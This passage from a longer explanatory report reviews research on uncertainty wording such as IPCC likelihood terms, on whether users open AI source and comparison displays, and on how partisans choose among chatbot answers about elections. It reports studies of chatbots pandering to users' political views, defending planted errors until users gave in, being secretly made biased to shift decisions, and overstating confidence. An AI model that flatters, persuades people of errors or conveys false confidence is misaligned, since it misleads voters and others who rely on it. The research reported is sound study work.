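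Authors normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. They must also write a *traceable account*, which explains in the chapter how they judged the evidence and agreement behind a finding. When the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as fact, with no qualifier.

The IPCC's sixth assessment still used five confidence levels and a likelihood table, as R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* describes. The IPCC's 2021 report also introduced the phrase "low likelihood", using it 115 times and "unlikely" 99 times.

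### How readers pull the words towards 50%

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked them to estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the probability words, some could also click a button to open the IPCC's table defining them, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each word.

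| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the IPCC's numerical ranges, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. A quarter of participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing the ranges reduced the share of estimates that fell outside them from 53% to 41%. The typical reading of "very unlikely" stayed above 10% even when the range was on the screen.

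The researchers changed four of the sentences to get enough examples of each phrase, which produced awkward double negatives such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue". The awkward wording probably does not explain the results, since readings did not differ systematically between sentences with the same phrase.

The table behind the button helped much less than the printed numbers. For the four phrases above, only 13.5% of people's ranges fell wholly inside the IPCC's when they could open the table, compared with 6.1% when they had no guidance. A chatbot that explains its probability words on a separate help page would probably also have little effect.

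*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study from 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Putting numbers beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases and made readings more similar across languages.

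Translation can also change how readers interpret probability words. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's meanings and varied more. A designer who translates an election display for voters should therefore test the words again in each language.

Budescu also thinks the IPCC chose the wrong cut-offs. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that many organizations have official lists of probability words but have tested only a few of them. The researchers set new ranges for four phrases based on how Americans ordinarily understand them, then checked those ranges against responses from Australia and the UK. About 40% of the responses matched the new ranges, while 26% matched the IPCC's.

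Part of that gain may come from widening the ranges. The IPCC's range for "very likely" covers only ten percentage points, and readers' estimates are more likely to fall within a wider one. But a wider range also tells readers less. If "very likely" could mean 75%, an author would need another term for a 95% chance. Printing the number avoids this trade-off because it keeps the meaning precise without making readers guess it.

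### What political views change

The first experiment found no consistent link between people's attitudes to climate change and how they read the words. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that Budescu and his colleagues repeated the research in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. This time, how people read the words was associated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. The earlier volunteers all came from one university community, so they may have been too similar politically to reveal the link.

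In the national sample, putting numbers beside the words helped people regardless of their ideology or environmental views. This is the most encouraging result for a political display because it suggests that numbers also help readers who don't already accept the science. It does not show that the numbers removed the difference between political camps.

A numerical range can also leave room for partisan reading. If a forecast is "5,000 to 35,000 jobs lost", readers may wonder whether every figure is equally likely or the middle is the best guess. *Seeing what you want to see* (Dieckmann et al., 2017) reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected how they interpreted such ranges. Differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability did not explain the effect, but it weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A display that gives a range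 should therefore state which values are most likely.

### When a low probability sounds like a dispute

Readers also draw conclusions about scientific agreement from words meant to describe only probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants imagined a scientist at a televised round-table discussion. When the scientist called a 3 °C rise in temperature "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 26% when the scientist said there was "a small probability" of that rise. Yet people gave the two phrases similar probabilities, about 19% and 15% on average.

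In another experiment, 802 UK participants read an IPCC projection about 3 °C of warming and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree. The average estimate was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Political conservatism did not explain this difference, which was smaller or absent when a projection exceeded participants' expectations.

Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases such as "a small probability" for outcomes that the evidence supports. Whether this makes readers better informed depends on how much scientists agree. If economists are divided over a forecast, a phrase that makes them sound united would mislead voters. With a numerical probability, a designer can state the level of agreement separately instead of having to find a word that implies it.

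### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether printing a range makes people distrust a figure, as an election office might worry. They ran four online experiments and also tested this on the BBC News website. In the first online experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. They saw an estimate alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

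The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The numerical range had no significant effect on either. In a second experiment, again only the verbal statement lowered trust in the number, but neither format significantly lowered trust in the writers.

The comparison favours numbers, but it is not quite fair to words. A range such as "1,413,000 to 1,555,000" unemployed people shows how large the error might be, while "somewhat higher or lower" does not. An IPCC term with a published definition is more informative than that phrase, so it might reduce trust less.

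People's prior beliefs about a topic affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. For example, a voter who opposes a higher minimum wage might distrust an estimate of small job losses, but no more so when it comes with a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with Covid-19 figures. In its survey experiment with 10,519 people, giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the number's source.

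Keeping people's trust is only useful if they also understand the range. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the stated uncertainty did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. People apparently noticed the uncertainty but could not judge its size without context. For an estimate of job losses, a display could supply that context by giving each end of the range as a share of all jobs in the state.

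### The wage forecast in the IPCC's format

The earlier example gave a 75% chance that the minimum-wage measure would cost the state fewer than 20,000 jobs by its third year. In the IPCC's format, with invented ratings for the research, the forecast might read:

*By the third year, the measure would likely (66–100% probability) cost the state fewer than 20,000 jobs, compared with similar states that did not raise their wage. Medium confidence: robust evidence, medium agreement.*

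Suppose the display left out everything except "would likely cost the state fewer than 20,000 jobs". Two voters could then read it very differently:

- *A supporter of the measure* takes "likely" to mean about 95% and pictures a loss of perhaps 2,000 jobs, since that is also fewer than 20,000. This voter concludes that jobs are hardly at risk.
- *An opponent* takes "likely" to mean about 55% and pictures a loss of nearly 20,000, with an almost even chance of something worse. This voter concludes that the measure is a gamble.

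Printing "66–100%" rules out the opponent's 55% but not the supporter's 95%, so the official range is itself slightly lopsided as a correction. A narrower range of 70–80%, which both the IPCC's guidance and Budescu's recommendations would allow, rules out both. But it does not settle whether the expected loss is closer to 2,000 or 20,000. The display would have to add that information:

| Jobs lost by the third year | Probability |
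|---|---|
| Fewer than 20,000 (most likely about 10,000) | 70–80% |
| 20,000 or more | 20–30% |
| More than 40,000 (included in the row above) | 1–5% |

The second row restates the first as the chance of the opposite outcome. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. The last row follows their advice to describe unlikely outcomes with serious consequences. A supporter and an opponent who saw all three rows would at least be reading the same forecast.

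### Would the system work for a chatbot?

A fixed vocabulary would prevent some false disagreements in a comparison display. If one model writes "probably" and another writes "likely", the synthesizer may report a difference even though both words stand for a 75% probability. But telling models to follow the IPCC's table would standardize only their language. When an IPCC author writes "likely", named scientists have judged the evidence and explained their reasoning, and review editors help to keep the terms consistent. A chatbot's "likely" comes from patterns it learned in training. If asked for a traceable account, it would generate more text, which might not describe how it chose the word.

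Expert judgement has weaknesses too. The guidance warns that groups tend to settle on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each member write down an assessment before the discussion begins. Nobody can yet check a forecast about the climate in 2100, but a tester could score a chatbot on hundreds of registration deadlines within days, and software could then choose the probability word for deadlines from the chatbot's record of right and wrong answers. No such record exists for job losses, so it is safer to quote a probability from named economists and link to their reasoning.

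Printing numbers beside probability words has the strongest experimental support, but it helps only if the numbers are right. Models tend to overstate their confidence, so a reader who takes "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the model's own estimate may end up closer to the truth by accident. Printing that estimate would correct the misreading but pass the model's overconfidence on to the reader. Designers should therefore correct a model's calibration before making its confidence easier to read.

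Keeping likelihood separate from agreement matters even more for a panel of chatbots than for the IPCC. Under the IPCC guidance, evidence is most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent, high-quality lines. Five models that learned from the same websites are not independent evidence, so "5 of 5 models agree" should not raise the displayed probability or appear as "high agreement". That label should describe the studies or official sources behind a claim. Any count of the models needs a separate label, such as "models giving this answer".

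The rule against using "about as likely as not" for ignorance would also help. A chatbot that finds no research on a local ballot measure should tell the voter so rather than answer "50%", which would suggest that someone had weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

The IPCC's permission to leave out the qualifier may be the most useful part of its system for displaying a registration deadline. If the state's website gives October 19 as the deadline for online registration in the current election, the display can state the date and link to the page. Writing "very likely October 19" would add doubt about a date the state has already set.

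## Whether people use these displays outside experiments

Printing an official link or a probability beside a registration deadline helps only the voters who look at it. Most of the experiments described so far put the display directly in front of participants, and some also made sure that they read it. In ordinary use, a display can fail at four steps:

- *Offer*: the voter's chatbot doesn't have the display, or reserves it for certain subscribers.
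- *Notice*: the display is on the screen, but the voter doesn't see it.
- *Opening*: the voter sees a link or button but doesn't click on it.
- *Effect*: the voter reads the display and then does what they would have done anyway.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes a similar sequence of noticing, understanding and responding that researchers use to study warnings. Experiments on AI errors rarely measure the early steps. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed these experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that nearly every study measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they had doubted it.

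### Comparison modes and standing notices

Most voters cannot use the commercial comparison modes described earlier, because of their price or licence requirements. None of the studies below measured how many people with access to these modes open them.

The warning that chatbot users see most often is the standing notice that the AI "can make mistakes". It is hard to know how many people notice it, because people's memories of such notices are unreliable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 97.8% of participants who were shown a label before a chat saying they would be talking to an AI remembered it, but 29.5% of those who were shown no label also said they remembered one. A permanent notice is probably easier to miss than a label shown just before a chat, because people stop noticing repeated warnings.

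Making people notice a general warning may not be enough to change their behavior. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people edited AI-written opinion paragraphs. Some first had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, such as one that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it to their own. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not affect whether medical students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses.

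People tend to prefer warnings that include what to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Respondents disliked general warnings and responded better to guidance on checking results. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested real-time warnings in chats, a participant wrote, "I wish this would highlight what part is a hallucination."

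### How often people open sources

The best field evidence on whether people open further information comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 distinct searches produced a summary, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was none. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary (26%) than a page without one (16%).

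Summaries may appear more often on questions that need no further reading, which could explain part of the difference. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that the differences remained after they accounted for the form of the search and individual habits. But the data are observational, so they cannot prove that the summaries caused people to click less.

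The 1% figure may also be slightly too low. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources, and they reran the searches in April, by which time the summaries might have changed. Some phone users would have had to tap "Show more" before they saw any sources. The figure also measures visits rather than people, so someone who ignores the sources in 99 summaries might still open a source about a registration deadline. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, reports that Google executives do not believe such studies, but that Google has refused its repeated requests to release the click data.

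People may open few sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but moved the cursor over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. The sample is tiny, and the students had no personal stake in the answers.

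Google's double-check feature is closer to an uncertainty display. It searches the web for content related to a Gemini answer, then highlights statements in green if it finds similar content and orange if it finds content that is likely to differ. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* notes that users need another click to see what the colours mean. An earlier Google help page told users to click a button directly under the answer, while Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* tells them to open a "More" menu first. Google does not appear to have published usage figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether moving the feature into a menu reduced its use, or whether Google moved it because few people used it.

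### Checking and doubting during a conversation

Counting clicks misses people who question the chatbot directly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) looked for such questioning in two collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. It paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message. An AI model labelled replies to checkable claims as accepting, checking ("Are you sure?") or challenging ("The notice says Monday"). Of the 368,644 replies it labelled, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

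This suggests much more scrutiny than the 1% of visits in which people clicked on a source, but the two figures measure different things. Biswas and Lin included only answers that received a reply, so a voter who read a registration deadline and closed the window would not appear in the data, whether they trusted the date or looked it up. People who share their conversations may also differ from other users.

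The scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the most sceptical tenth had checks or challenges in more than 70% of those replies. Conversations that began with a search for information were more likely to be in this group (12.4%) than those that began with a writing task (5.2%). An election question is more like a search for information, but the study did not report on elections separately.

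Users were only slightly more likely to check answers with uncertain wording. If confident answers received 20 checks for every 100 acceptances, the estimate implies that otherwise similar answers with uncertain wording would receive about 22. The wording may not have caused this difference, since a chatbot might hedge more on claims that people would question anyway. Users also had few links to open. In the released records, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

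Doubting an answer does not always lead people to reject it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people recruited from two universities worked with a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them. They recorded participants' clicks, scrolling and typing, then looked for patterns linked to how many errors people accepted.

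They found five such patterns. People who relied less on the chatbot read the task carefully before they began. People who relied more on it copied text often and with little editing, kept returning to the chatbot for each decision, and moved around the page in large jumps instead of correcting specific words. In the fifth pattern, nine people paused and rewrote their questions, apparently doubting the answer, but still accepted the error. One participant reported, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

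A search engine was available on the same screen, but participants had only 15 minutes per task, and the researchers warned them that their pay might be reduced if they did not complete it with the chatbot. Voters at home have more time, but they could still make the same mistake if they argued with a chatbot about a deadline instead of opening the state's website.

### The people who already compare

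Some people already check AI output themselves, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that people ignore these displays. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, about 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Other surveys seem to contradict this. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites one in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. All three could be accurate, because a person who checks one answer in 20 does so "some of the time" but not regularly.

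Using several chatbots is also common in some groups. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 170 active users in a tech-savvy sample used an average of 2.83 AI platforms, but these users may not have asked each platform the same questions. Among 45 Claude users, those who used more models were less satisfied with Claude, which suggests that some were looking for a replacement.

*One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer view of what such people do. Ten adults aged 23 to 29 kept a diary of their AI use for four days, producing 129 entries, then gave interviews. The researchers chose people who regularly used at least two models, and most were graduate students, software developers or designers. All ten had a main model and turned to others when needed.

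Only four of the ten participants described checking one model's answer with another. One pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT to "provoke a debate". Another asked Gemini to find evidence for ChatGPT's answer, then asked ChatGPT whether the evidence was correct. Four participants, including one who cross-checked, sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining their background to a new one was too much trouble. The participants were selected for using several models, so cross-checking is probably much rarer among voters in general.

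People also compare AI answers on websites built for that purpose. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) describes 24,069 conversations from a platform that shows two AI search answers side by side. Users chose a winner or declared a tie in about half of the conversations. This suggests that many people will judge two answers when both are already on the screen, although these users had chosen to visit a comparison site, and some may have voted after only a glance.

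### What comparing costs a voter

A comparison takes time to read. At 250 words a minute, three typical ChatGPT answers (about 1,500 words) would take six minutes to read per ballot item, or two hours for a ballot with 20 items. Reading one answer per item would take about 40 minutes.

In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 428 people judged the sentiment of short texts with help from an AI. Those who also saw opinions that often conflicted with the AI took longer to decide than those who saw opinions that mostly agreed with it. A display that compares models therefore takes the most time to use when the models disagree, which is when it might be most useful.

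Voters can avoid subscription fees by using two free chatbots, but then they have to ask every question twice and explain their priorities to each one. Whether they bother may depend on how much a wrong answer would affect them. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". A voter who is given the wrong registration deadline could lose the chance to vote, but a wrong belief about the minimum-wage measure has very little effect on that voter personally, because one vote will almost never decide the result.

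A single answer is especially attractive for obscure races, where voters have few other sources. If two chatbots disagree about a candidate for judge, a voter may have no way to resolve the disagreement and will have spent extra time and become less certain.

### Are the displays mostly ignored?

The claim has the strongest support on whether people open the displays. In a large sample of ordinary browsing and a small study of students, people seldom clicked on sources when a summary had already answered their question. General warnings also appear to have little effect, even on people who have to acknowledge them.

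The claim is mostly untested for comparison displays. The clearest obstacle to testing it is that few voters have access to one, so low use wouldn't show that people ignore them. Low click rates for sources suggest that few people would open a comparison behind a button, but they are weaker evidence about a disagreement flag that appears automatically beside a date, because the flag gives readers a reason to look further and a source link doesn't.

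### A display that 5% of users open

Suppose 100,000 voters ask a chatbot for a registration deadline, and 10,000 of them would accept a wrong date. A comparison display halves errors among the people who open it, but only 5,000 people (5%) do. Its benefit depends on who those people are:

| Who opens the display | Openers who would have accepted a wrong date | Errors prevented | Overall error rate |
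|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 500 | 250 | 9.75% |
| Mostly careful users | 200 | 100 | 9.90% |
| Mainly people who find the answer suspicious | 2,000 | 1,000 | 9.00% |

Errors would fall by 50% in an experiment that made everyone read the display, but by between 1% and 10% across all users if opening it were optional. The last row assumes that people given a wrong date are six times as likely to open the display as people given a correct one, which is optimistic when wrong answers look as polished as correct ones.

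The 5% could also have several causes. For example, the company might offer the display to 40% of users, half of whom notice it, and a quarter of those who notice it might open it. Offering it to everyone would then raise the share to 12.5% without any change to the design, if the new users behaved the same way.

A display that appears automatically could do more good even with a much weaker effect. If everyone saw it and it prevented only 5% of errors, it would stop 500 people from accepting a wrong date, twice as many as in the first row. But it would also reach the 90,000 people with the right date, and if it made 1% of them switch to a wrong one, it would cause 900 errors.

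## How partisans choose among conflicting answers

Voters may use a comparison display to find the answer they want instead of the right one. This is *motivated selection*, which means choosing, reading or believing the answer that suits one's political side. It is rarely a problem with a registration deadline, since neither October 5 nor October 19 is better news for one party. It is more likely with the wage measure, because supporters want to hear that job losses will be small and opponents want to hear that they will be large.

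A voter can be selective about which model to ask, which answers to read and which to believe. Researchers have found clear political patterns in the first two choices, but much weaker ones in the third.

Some of this selection is reasonable. A voter who cares most about small employers has good reason to prefer a recommendation that gives the most weight to those employers' costs. But it is a mistake to accept the highest estimate of job losses because it supports a no vote, since the voter's preferences don't affect how many jobs the measure would eliminate.

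### Which model people ask

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 US adults chose between two chatbots to check political headlines. Both ran on GPT 5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to convey left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning sites and principles. The menu listed example sources for each bot, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but did not state the bots' politics.

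Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left bot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right bot. The higher figure for liberals doesn't necessarily mean they are more partisan, since 75.4% of moderates also chose the left bot, perhaps because they found its sources more credible. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the left bot and conservatives were 40 points less likely. This doesn't prove that conservatives are more partisan either, because liberals could not have exceeded the moderates' figure by more than 25 points.

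Partisans also tend to use different AI models outside experiments. On the social network X, users can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post by tagging the bot in a reply. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed about 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

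Users' requests were less partisan than their choice of bot. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, so Republicans were not using the bots mainly to attack the other side. Users also could not count on a bot to debunk the post they doubted. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post in early 2026, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time.

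### Which answers people read

When a display shows several answers side by side, readers still choose which ones to spend time on. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three studies of how people make such choices with ChatGPT. In the first, the researchers examined what users typed and found little sign that users were seeking support for their own views, and no sign that they were avoiding opposing ones.

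The preference for agreeable information was clearer once people could see answers. In the second study, 970 participants saw responses that agreed with their views, opposed them or gave both sides. They rated the opposing responses least credible and were more likely to look for agreeable information afterwards. In the third, 495 participants saw previews of arguments and chose more that agreed with their views than opposed them. The previews are similar to the short summaries in a comparison table, so a voter using such a table might open only the answer they agree with.

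Sometimes voters do not have to choose, because the chatbot adapts to them, as several did in Timoneda's audit. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok with AI-simulated users who revealed their politics only indirectly. In 60% to 90% of the conversations, which covered immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users with different politics.

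### Which answers people believe

In their other experiment, He and colleagues had 412 US adults use both bots. Participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four headlines with one bot and four with the other, and rated each headline again after at least one exchange. Half of the headlines were false. Half would have been good news for one party, and half for the other. The table shows the average change in trust in this experiment and in the one where participants chose a bot.

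| Headline | Bot's verdict | Used both bots | Chose one bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People mostly followed the verdict whether it was right or wrong. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines and had inconsistent effects on trust in true ones, though not every change was statistically significant.

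The bot's politics had very little influence. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more after checks by a bot designed to share the participant's politics. If one trust change were picked at random from each group, the one with the like-minded bot would be larger only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no such effect.

The one exception was that when a true headline favoured the other party, a correct check raised trust less if the participant saw the bot as politically distant, and more if the bot seemed moderate. This may be motivated disbelief, but participants rated the bots' politics after seeing the verdicts, so an unwelcome verdict could have made a bot seem more distant.

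The experiment's main limitation as a guide to display design is that participants never saw two verdicts on the same headline. It shows that people accept an answer from an uncongenial source when it is the only one they have. Rejecting that answer would be easier with a second one beside it.

The bots were also unusually accurate. They had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible, and each labelled at least 80% of true and false headlines correctly, so people lost little accuracy by choosing a congenial bot. In an earlier study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones. According to He and colleagues, ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines in that study as true and had no live web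 search.

### When people know which model they are reading

A well-known AI model's name can make people's reactions more partisan. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by AI models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But reactions divided along party lines when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. This only partly matches the choices people made on X, because Perplexity's users there leaned Democratic.

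The two bots by He and colleagues had no public reputation, while Grok is closely associated with Elon Musk. That could explain why a source's politics mattered more in one experiment than the other. A display that shows company names beside answers would be closer to the Grok condition.

Without such a cue, partisans can follow a model that leans against them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then revised it. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

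Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved about 8% the other way. Both groups' changes to education funding differed significantly from those of people who used the neutral model.

People who noticed the bias were no less affected by it, but those who said they knew more about AI were affected slightly less. Both findings are correlations, because the researchers did not assign people to notice bias or know about AI. In a similar study of 336 people, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), moderates seemed easier to persuade, and some people with more extreme views may have become more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them.

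In these studies, one opposing chatbot can change partisans' minds about a budget or a headline, at least for a few minutes, which makes it hard to argue that they believe only what suits them. None of the studies tested whether it still does so when another chatbot on the same screen supports their original view.

### How often Grok and Perplexity disagree

Picking a fact-checker changes what a user learns only when the fact-checkers disagree. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. They strongly disagreed on 13.6%, with one calling the post true and the other false, and differed more mildly on the remaining third. A partisan who asked both could therefore choose between opposite verdicts on about one post in seven.

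Wack and Warren found more agreement in 2026, but they counted only claims on which Grok had given a clear verdict and that Perplexity could resolve. On those claims, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This leaves out much of the milder disagreement, which involves mixed verdicts or unresolved claims.

Professional fact-checkers are an imperfect standard for settling these disputes because they often disagree with each other. On 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 matched a fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts on 188 posts, close to the 59.3% rate among fact-checkers. Some of the disagreement between bots probably arises because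 some posts are hard to classify, and that difficulty also gives partisans an easy excuse to reject an unwelcome verdict.

### Why people who accept neutral answers still take sides

Choosing chatbots along partisan lines seems to conflict with evidence that people like neutral answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 Americans rated answers to political questions without knowing which model had written them. Answers with a short paragraph for each side got similar approval from both sides, with an average gap below 5%. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers that took the rater's side.

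This shows that partisans find balanced answers acceptable, though they approve slightly more of answers that agree with them. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a preference for neutrality, in this case in news headlines. People rated politically central headlines highest and headlines aligned with the other side lowest.

The two sets of findings are compatible. He and colleagues offered no neutral bot, so participants who wanted one had to choose the bot that seemed less biased to them. Participants also chose from a list of news outlets before seeing any answers, while the people who approved of balanced answers judged finished text with no name attached. The same voter might choose the left bot from a menu and still approve of a balanced answer about the wage measure.

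People may also mistake agreement for neutrality. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users consistently trusted and preferred chatbots that flattered their opinions. If a voter already believes that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs, an answer that confirms this may look like plain fact, while one that mentions 20,000 lost jobs may look slanted. Such a voter would choose a partisan answer while trying to find a neutral one.

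### More answers give more room to pick

If five models answer independently, and each answer about the wage measure has a 30% chance of suiting a particular voter, the chance that none suits the voter is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The voter will therefore find at least one answer that suits them about 83% of the time.

When models share a political lean, each answer is more likely to suit voters on one side and less likely to suit those on the other. The models' answers are also correlated, so five models offer less variety than five independent ones would. The table uses invented rates for three voters, and its last two columns assume that all the models give one shared answer either half the time or every time.

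| Panel's lean | One answer suits the voter | At least one of five suits, if independent | If shared half the time | If always shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the voter | 10% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 30% | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| Towards the voter | 50% | 97% | 73% | 50% |

Since most models lean left in American tests, supporters of the wage measure would more often be in the bottom row and opponents in the top one. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports a related asymmetry. In nearly 150,000 controlled conversations, models were more receptive to left-leaning users than right-leaning ones. But models' lean varies by issue, so designers would need to measure these rates for wages before assuming which side has more choice among answers.

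Partisans who dislike every answer on the panel won't necessarily end up better informed. They may accept the panel's answer, but they may also dismiss the whole display or swap in a different model if the interface allows it.

When models err independently, their majority is more reliable, but a partisan is also more likely to find at least one model that wrongly gives the answer they want. In the earlier example of five independent models that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 6% of yes/no questions. Suppose a voter instead believes the welcome answer whenever at least one model gives it. If the welcome answer is false, the voter is wrong whenever any model errs, which happens 67% of the time. If it is true, the voter is almost never wrong. If the two cases are equally common, the voter is wrong on about 34% of questions, compared with 20% when asking only one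 model.

This voter is an extreme case, and the headline experiments suggest that most people respond to verdicts they dislike. Still, the same display could help one voter and mislead another, and an average across all users would not show the difference.

### Designs that might limit picking

| Design | What it could limit | Whether researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the models' names | Trusting or rejecting an answer because of its maker | In part, with single fact-checks |
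| Show answers in random order | One model always benefiting from first place | In part, but not with conflicting political answers |
| Show reasons before verdicts | Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion | No direct test |

*Hiding the names* has the best support, because the partisan reactions to Grok appeared when people knew they were reading Grok. But it also deprives voters of useful information. In the IFPG audit, error rates differed greatly between chatbots, so a name can be a fair reason to doubt an answer about voting rules. A display could reveal the names after the reader has judged the answers. Readers might still guess a model's politics from its sources, especially if the interface colours left-leaning sources blue and right-leaning ones red, as the bots by He and colleagues did.

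*Random order* is easy to implement but probably has little effect. He and colleagues varied which bot people used first and found no effect on trust. But each bot checked different headlines, so this doesn't show whether order matters when two answers conflict. Order did matter in the experiment on Nobel laureates, where a wrong passage had extra influence when it came first. Shuffling the answers would spread that influence among the models, but readers looking for an answer they like could still find it in any position.

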